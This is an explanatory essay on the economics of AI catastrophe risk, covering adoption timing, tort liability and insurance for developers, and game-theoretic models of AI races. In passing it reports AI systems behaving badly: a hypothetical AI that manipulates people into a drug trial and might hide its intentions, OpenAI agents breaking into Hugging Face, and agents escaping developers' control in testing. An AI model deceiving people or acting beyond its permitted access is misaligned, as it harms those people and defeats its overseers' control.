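Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a case where delay is worthwhile because people learn from it. A new technology can spread through every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their main example, society starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimated chance falls to about 8% after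 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

With the two technologies equally suited to each sector, as in that example, it is best for a sector to adopt the new one when

N − O > μλη[O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain, which is the sector's output with the new technology (N) minus its output with the old one (O). The right side is the expected loss. Here μ is the believed probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly chance of arriving if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. D is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

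When damage ranges from one to five times output, adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A better technology should spread more slowly here because the damage grows along with its power. The exact figures are sensitive to the gap between the discount rate and the new technology's growth rate, ρ − g_N. With the example's 4% discount rate, raising the growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks that gap from 1.4 to 0.2 percentage points, so the same damage counts seven times as heavily.

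The case for slow adoption also depends on the harm being large and hard to reverse. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster. Acemoglu and Lensman add that quick adoption may be best where regulation or something else can prevent misuse, and that early use might teach people how to avoid harm. They assume that firms capture the whole benefit of the technology but count only part of the damage, so firms in their model always adopt too early. If firms kept only 2.2% of the benefit, many would adopt too late.

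Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, makes the strongest case against delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance x that it kills everyone is below 97% (from (1 − x)·1,400 > 40).

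That figure compares launching now with never launching, and depends on an enormous medical success. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if the risk falls over time. Waiting another year is worth it, roughly, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who would die that year multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. In his models, it is best to launch at once if the risk is already low, because there is little left to remove. Waiting is better when the risk is high and safety research makes steady progress, though usually for less than ten years.

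Bostrom's models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. He gets a life expectancy of 40 years by assuming that 2.5% of people die every year. The actual share is about 0.8%, or 170,000 deaths a day. If the risk of extinction is 20%, waiting another year has to cut it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, but only 0.6 points at the actual rate. Both calculations also assume that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. New treatments take years to test and distribute, so much of the benefit would come later.

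Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, and says that his results do not by themselves recommend any policy. Counting future generations would change the answer a great deal, since he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Living people also disagree about timing, because the old and the sick have more to lose from waiting than the young do. In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply was that caring about children does favour waiting, but caring about ageing parents favours speed. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström classes Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

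In many of Bostrom's scenarios, though, the best plan includes a pause. He assumes that safety research will go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can experiment on it under controlled conditions, and that the easiest gains will come in the first weeks and months. He would therefore move quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then hold it back for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. Another possibility, raised in Jones's slides, is to concentrate on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research. If narrow systems could deliver most of the cures, far fewer people would die because superintelligence was delayed.

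In Bostrom's last model, developers decide when to end such a pause by testing the system repeatedly. They release it soon if it keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails. This does better than any fixed delay, provided the people in charge are willing to hold back a finished product because of a bad result.

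## Why do liability and insurance not make developers bear the full risk?

Under tort law, a person who carelessly injures a stranger has to pay damages. If developers expected to pay for all the harm they caused, L would equal H, and by Shavell's result they would choose the socially optimal safety effort without a tax or regulator. In practice, the damages a developer can expect to pay are much smaller than the harm, especially in the largest disasters. Insurance could make up some of the shortfall, but insurers offer almost no cover for those disasters.

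### What a developer owes under current law

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US tort law already covers AI developers. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A developer that fails in this duty is negligent and must pay for the resulting injuries and property damage. If researchers asked a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escaped and damaged millions of machines, the owners would have a plausible negligence case.

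Strict liability goes further, because the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives or keeping wild animals. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that they should add frontier AI development. According to van der Merwe and his co-authors, that is conceivable, but courts rarely add new activities.

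Weil objects that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but never whether the trip was worth the risk to others. With AI, they would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. A developer that knows the usual safeguards are weak can therefore install them, release the model and owe nothing for any harm that results.

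### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company takes too little care, because losses beyond its assets don't affect it. We can see the size of this effect in the invented example from the start if we set the developer's own loss L equal to its assets and keep total harm H at $500 billion. The best safety spending for society is $782 million.

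| Developer's assets | Safety effort | Shortfall from the optimum | Risk of disaster | Expected harm that nobody pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $139 million | $644 million | 1% | $4.8 billion |
| $50 billion | $322 million | $461 million | 0.4% | $1.8 billion |
| $100 billion | $461 million | $322 million | 0.2% | $800 million |
| $250 billion | $644 million | $139 million | 0.08% | $200 million |
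| $500 billion | $782 million | none | 0.04% | none |

Each time a company's assets double, it spends another $139 million on reducing the risk of a disaster, which halves that risk. A company that could pay for half the damage therefore still runs twice the risk it should.

The table assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that spent the full $782 million on care would owe nothing after a disaster. A company with $20 billion would still choose to be negligent, because its spending on care and expected damages would total only $339 million. A company with more than about $184 billion would find it cheaper to be careful. Negligence law can therefore make a company take full care even if it could never pay for the disaster, but this requires the court to know how much care is enough, which no court does for frontier AI.

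Outside AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the effect and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. However, it also notes that care is slightly cheaper for a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it, because if the disaster happened, victims would collect any money the company hadn't spent on care. At a 1% risk of disaster, the discount is only about 1%.

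### Why courts stop at the company's assets

A company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. Its shareholders can lose what they invested, but limited liability normally protects the rest of their wealth. Suppose a company worth $20 billion can release a model with a 99% chance of earning $1 billion and a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm. The shareholders' expected gain is $790 million, even though the expected loss to society as a whole, shareholders included, is about $4 billion.

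In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay any unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. Someone with a $20,000 stake in this company, a millionth of the total, would owe $480,000 after the disaster. The threat of such bills would lower a reckless company's share price long before any accident. But it would also deter ordinary savers from investing, and courts would have to pursue millions of people, many of them abroad.

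### Harm that nobody can trace, and harm by someone else

A victim has to know whom to sue. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Suppose a developer could pay for the whole $500 billion in harm, but courts would trace only one disaster in four to its source. The developer would then act as if it had $125 billion at stake and spend $505 million on safety. Courts could in principle correct for this by awarding damages of four times the harm in the cases they trace, but here that would come to $2 trillion. Weil points out that nobody would be entitled to sue over harms such as election interference or the spread of misinformation.

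A criminal who misuses an AI system is more obviously to blame than its developer. Courts now tend to excuse a manufacturer if it could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have warned so often about misuse that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Even so, van der Merwe and colleagues expect liability to vary from state to state, as it has for gun makers after mass shootings. Nuclear operators, by contrast, are liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

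Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could still leave no working courts. The threat of damages therefore gives even a rich developer no extra reason to avoid disasters this severe.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts can already award punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost. He would have courts award them whenever an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, and base the amount on the catastrophe the developer risked.

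He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall badly ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system willing to deceive and coerce people, and a more capable system of that kind might have hidden its intentions until it could do far more harm.

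Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and developers can expect 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. A court would add $10 billion in punitive damages to the damages for each near miss. A developer whose model has a 0.01% chance of causing the catastrophe can then expect an average of 0.1 near misses, and so $1 billion in punitive damages. That equals 0.01% of $10 trillion, so the developer faces the full expected cost of the catastrophe, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

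With only ten near misses per catastrophe, a developer would have to pay $1 trillion for each one. Weil accepts this limit. If a developer can pay at most $20 billion, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover harms up to $20 trillion, but ten would cover only $200 billion. If near misses proved rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, like that required for drugs. They may be rarest for the systems he fears most, since an AI that acts only when it can succeed gives no warning.

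American courts would also have trouble awarding such sums. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. A $10 billion award on top of a few million dollars in losses would far exceed that ratio. A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Developers would also have a new reason to hide near misses.

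The scheme also works only if someone sues. OpenAI itself called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Hugging Face chose not to sue, so no court could award it punitive damages.

### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when an AI company can't pay for all the harm it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. If a company with $20 billion did $500 billion of harm, its rivals would owe the remaining $480 billion, divided according to how risky each was. A rival with a quarter of their combined risk would pay $120 billion. State insurance funds in the US work similarly when an insurer fails.

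Friedman hopes that developers would then watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common audits. They know more about the technology than any regulator, and they would stand to lose billions of dollars if a competitor were careless. One objection is that a company will take more risks if others share the cost of the damage it causes. Friedman replies that the others should pay only after the company at fault has run out of money, so that it still has as much to lose as it does today.

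Friedman's formula for riskiness is less convincing. It would use computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure a developer's size more than its care. A company could lower its share by shrinking, but not by testing its models better. Developers might also need permission to cooperate, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption. Senator Josh Hawley has flatly rejected that idea, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

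A pool of AI companies would also have limited funds. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. The industry could probably pay for a disaster on the scale of Katrina, but one on the scale of Covid-19 might exceed its combined wealth, especially since the value of every AI company would fall at the same time.

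### What insurers can and cannot cover

Compulsory insurance could in theory solve the problem of limited assets. An insurer that covered the full $500 billion in the example would charge a careful developer far less than a careless one. The premium would work like a Pigouvian tax, except that the insurer would estimate the risk instead of the government.

No insurer sells such a policy. Trout estimates that the most coverage any company can buy is about $20 billion. He expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would rule out many of the AI disasters people worry about. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base a price.

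AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds instead, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money and earn high interest, but lose the money if a defined disaster happens. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, and coverage cost 10% to 14% of the sum covered per year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. The proposal says this could grow to $5 billion within some years, but even that would be a hundredth of the harm in the example. The developers' payments would depend on independent safety ratings, which could be useful whatever the size of the fund.

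### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it isn't. He asked which companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, OpenAI and Anthropic might if they could raise the money from investors, and several smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. He doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents.

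Trout puts more blame on the race for market share, which favours research with quick returns over research on rare disasters. Safety research also costs a lot up front, and rivals can copy the results. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each has an incentive to rely on the others' caution. Finally, he thinks founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, preferably from a single insurer that the developers own jointly, which could set standards and fund research for all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the study.

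His figures come from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By October 2026, Khomyn was writing about its stock market listing at $2 trillion. A $20 billion bill would be 1% of that, so there is now a stronger case that the leading developers could pay it.

But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover that much. An AI disaster could cost more. Weil gives the example of a catastrophe that kills a million people. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, so those deaths would amount to $14.2 trillion in harm, seven times Anthropic's value. In the model behind the table, a company with $2 trillion to lose would take seven times the optimal risk of such an event. Another $20 billion of insurance would lead it to spend about $2 million more on safety. The largest developers can pay for most accidents, but they could not pay the full damages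 from the catastrophes that are the main reason to regulate.

A company's market value is also a better measure of how much liability can deter it than of how much it could pay victims. The owners of a $2 trillion company have $2 trillion to lose, but victims could collect only what the company was still worth after the disaster. That could be much less, because much of an AI company's value lies in software, reputation and staff who can leave.

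### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced the same difficulty with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each reactor's owner to buy private insurance and limits what owners owe for an accident. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the owners contribute to a common fund, much as Friedman proposes for AI. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion. Victims can count on quick payment up to that sum, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond it.

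The limit is also a subsidy, since operators pay no premium for the harm above it. The subsidy is worth the expected cost of that harm, which nobody has to include in a budget. A similar cap for AI could seriously weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm. With a $20 billion cap, a developer able to pay the full $500 billion in the example would spend no more on safety than one with only $20 billion, because neither would have to pay for harm above the cap.

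Kierans and colleagues think liability caps could reward developers that adopt strict safety standards. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent accidents. He argues that nuclear regulators could rely on detailed safety rules to prevent accidents, but no one knows how to write equivalent rules for advanced AI.

Insurance alone did not make American reactors safe. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident happened at a plant whose insurer was already monitoring its customers. Afterwards, American reactor operators realised that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their jointly owned insurer now requires membership of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout takes this as his model for AI, but he adds that the system depends on a federal regulator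 that can revoke an operator's licence.

### California's lawsuit and the bills in Congress

California's case against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, shows how a government can sue when the direct victim will not. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

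The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, that would be $200,000 per defendant, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The count could be much higher, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state has also requested a court order to change how the company works, which may matter more than the money because it would make a judge something like OpenAI's safety regulator.

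Several bills in Congress would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people bring federal claims for defective design and failure to warn, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A business that only uses an AI system could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would allow strict liability claims and void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

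Two proposals from October 2026 address harm to third parties more directly. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A proposal by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it had reason to know that its agents could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The threat of prison can still deter managers when their company has no money left to pay damages.

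Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many civil suits if they disclose certain information, according to NBC News Clone, an unofficial adaptation of an NBC report. Other drafts would override some state AI laws. The House's Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would suspend state rules on model development for three years but keep general state law (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), so ordinary negligence suits should survive. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 and are preparing liability bills, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain under a Republican president.

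### Lawsuits as a supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation by a government agency over lawsuits if they had to pick one. An agency can require precautions against disasters whose damages no company could pay, and against harms such as election interference that give nobody grounds to sue. It can also act before anyone is hurt, whereas a tort case may take years and usually ends in a settlement that doesn't clarify the law. An agency can bind a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe and so may well be the first to release something dangerous.

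They also worry that strict liability would stop projects that mostly benefit people other than the developer. Weil replies that customers can pay for the risk through higher prices. That is a good answer for benefits to customers, at least if competitors face the same liability and also have to raise their prices. It doesn't help with benefits to people who never buy the product.

The authors would still keep a role for courts, which can judge a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may also find many courts harder to influence than one regulator. The authors are therefore wary of giving immunity to every developer that follows the official rules, since developers would then have little reason to do more than the rules require.

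Negligence law can also discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their own models, because a company that tests for a danger and records what it finds creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use against it. Lawmakers could address this by requiring the tests, or by letting developers use their records in court to show that they took care.

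## How can competition make developers take more risk than they want?

A developer that had to pay for every harm it caused might still go too fast, because it would lose customers to a rival if it slowed down. Some AI executives describe their own position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both remarks as the puzzle their economic model is meant to explain.

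Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the executives' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Whether AI development fits that description depends on how dangerous the technology is.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion to the winner, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. Each firm can test its model thoroughly or cut testing short. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. A firm that cuts testing short while its rival is careful wins 80% of the time, but the risk rises to 15%. If both cut testing short, their chances are even again and the risk is 25%. These invented numbers give the following expected payoffs, in billions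 of dollars.

| | B is careful | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 17, B 68 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 68, B 17 | A 37.5, B 37.5 |

If B is careful, A earns 68 by cutting testing and 47.5 by being careful. If B cuts testing, A earns 37.5 by doing the same and 17 by being careful. So A cuts testing whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 37.5 each and a 25% risk, when they could have had 47.5 each and a 5% risk. This happens even though both firms understand the danger, and the table leaves out the harm to outsiders.

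The trap depends on careful testing taking time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states more exactly that a dollar spent on responsible development has to buy less speed than a dollar spent elsewhere, though it may still buy some. In the worst case, firms keep cutting back on responsible development until winning is barely worth the risk. Drug companies also gain a lot from being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

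Suppose instead that cutting testing is more dangerous, with a risk of 45% if one firm does it and 65% if both do. A firm that cuts testing alone now earns 44, less than the 47.5 it earns when both are careful, so it will be careful if it trusts its rival to be. If it expects its rival to cut testing, it still does better by cutting too (17.5 against 11). Mutual caution and mutual cutting are therefore both Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

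*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the choice between building superintelligence and pausing changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning, D the (negative) value of a catastrophe, and zero the value of nobody building. If q is the probability of catastrophe, a player whose rival has paused gains by building only if (1 − q)W + qD is above zero. The game therefore becomes a stag hunt once q exceeds W/(W + |D|). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

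This formula does not depend on how much a player hates losing the race, because a player who is sure the rival has paused cannot lose it. This is surprising, since fear of a rival's victory is the usual argument for racing. A commenter pointed out that W could be very large for anyone who hopes superintelligence will save them from old age, and such a person would keep building at much higher risks.

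Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division in a model where firms advance step by step. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is relatively high, each wants to stop if the other does. But a firm may know that its rival would like to stop without knowing whether it has stopped. This paper and their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) both examine when rivals can stop without government involvement.

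### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses any safety level s between 0 and 1, instead of choosing between just two levels. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

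A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so a team can overtake the others just by dropping precautions.

The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen safety s, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. Against that, it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and that win is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

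s = μ/(en)

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen full safety, each would have expected 0.5. The race halves the value of the project to the teams themselves.

When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a close rival can't afford much caution. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

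| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill always make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

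Armstrong and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding that teams are safest when they lack information about capabilities, but this finding also depends most on the details of the model. In their model the team with the highest score always wins, so two teams that discover they are nearly tied will give up almost any amount of safety for a tiny advantage. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two competitors, so the one with the better score is only more likely to win. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, unless small leads nearly settle the race. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, and with enough luck in the race this effect outweighs the danger from competitors who learn that they are close.

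Armstrong's model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race gets more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to the outcome, because each side bears the burden of precautions that also protect its rival. Armstrong's teams also choose only once, and simultaneously. As Fudenberg and Koh note, this rules out watching a rival and responding, which is how real companies might hope to avoid taking more risk than they want.

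### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing that the older models combine. The first is the hazard externality. A lab that moves faster adds to a shared risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't count the added risk that others bear. The second is the contest for commercial leadership.

Gan's race begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses the share x of its computing power that goes into making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Lab n wants to maximise

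U_n = exp(−[H(x₁) + … + H(x_N)]/N) · exp(−r·T(x_n)) · (Π·p_n + B)

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, which would wipe out all of them. H(x) is the danger that builds up over the period if every lab spends a share x on capability research, and each lab contributes 1/N of it. The second factor discounts the lab's payoff by r = 0.25% for each of the T months it takes to finish. The last factor is what a surviving lab receives, which is its basic value B plus its chance p_n of the prize Π. With three labs, Gan sets Π at three times B, which makes the prize half of the industry's total value.

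Finishing early raises a lab's chance of the prize:

p_n = exp(−κ·T(x_n)) / [exp(−κ·T(x₁)) + … + exp(−κ·T(x_N))]

With κ = 0.075, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

A month of delay reduces the accumulated danger by an amount V, which Gan calls the value of a month. How large must V be for the delay to be worthwhile?

- If one rule binds every lab, the prize goes to one of them whatever the pace, so the only cost of a month's delay is the discount r. The rule accepts the month if V is at least r, or 0.25%.
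- A lab deciding alone also loses r, but its delay removes only its own part of the danger, V/N. If speed had no effect on the prize, it would accept the month if V were at least Nr, or 0.75%.
- A lab in a contest also loses some of its chance of the prize. That costs κ(N − 1)π/N a month, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value. It accepts the month only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, which is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

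A lab in a race will delay a month only if the delay adds at least 33 times as much safety as the labs would require if they decided together.

| | Value a month must have | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
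| One rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing leaves the labs worse off by their own accounting. After adjusting for the risk of catastrophe and discounting, each lab keeps about 24% of its stake when all three race, compared with about 79% under the common rule. This example has the same structure as the earlier payoff table, but adds a third lab and the passage of time.

The common rule sets the best pace for the labs, which could differ from the best pace for society. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a reason to go even slower, and the public's gains from better AI, which are a reason to go faster.

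### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% in the first row, the 18 months and the 50% of computing power are all inputs to the model. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and describes both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore estimates how differently the labs would behave without the rivalry if a race were as dangerous as these inputs assume. It isn't evidence that an AI race is likely to end in catastrophe.

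Gan also runs the model with a 25% risk at full speed. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay if it reduces danger by 1.7%, seven times the reduction required under the common rule. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. But labs gain much less from the rule at this lower full-speed risk. Their stakes rise from about 72% of full value to about 85%, so an industry that believed the 25% figure would have less reason to ask for a rule. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push labs beyond 50%.

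The benefit of delay is an assumption too. In the model, safety research adds knowledge at a steady rate per month, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Gan derived that rate from another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, a 40% risk if regulators limited how much danger each company could create. If safety research produced no knowledge, the result would reverse, because slower labs would only spend longer with dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. The 69-month figure is therefore doubtful if safety research makes little progress until the most advanced systems exist.

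Labs could still make progress at 0.06%, because Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. After 69 months a lab would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than it began with. But labs would have to keep buying chips at this rate for almost six years while their models improved slowly. It's hard to see who would pay for that, and Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. If the common rule could add at most 12 months of delay, the risk would fall only to 47%.

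### Is the prize or the hazard externality to blame?

Racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% to 75%. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of that gap. This result, which appears near the top of Gan's summary, suggests that the hazard externality hardly matters.

Removing the externality first gives a very different answer. Each lab then counts all the danger its own research adds but still competes for the prize, and the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest as well lowers the risk to 6%, but this second step accounts for only 39% of the total reduction.

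The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so removing either one lowers the hurdle more while the other is still present. A lab gains 2.75% for each month it saves (0.25% from discounting and 2.5% from better odds in the contest). Because the lab counts only a third of the danger, that gain weighs three times as much, which raises the hurdle to 8.3%. The hurdle would be 0.75% without the contest (three times 0.25%) and 2.75% without the externality.

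The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over the two orders. With a full-speed risk of 25%, it accounts for 69% if it goes first and 20% if it goes second, an average of 44%. Because the share depends on the order and the assumed risk, no single percentage is the true one. In both versions, holding each lab responsible for the danger it adds would leave much of the racing in place, since a lab would still gain by taking the prize from its rivals. On Gan's figures, the labs would still run a 33% risk, more than five times what they would choose together.

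Requiring more safety work has a similar limit. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put all the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls but not speed.

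### More competitors

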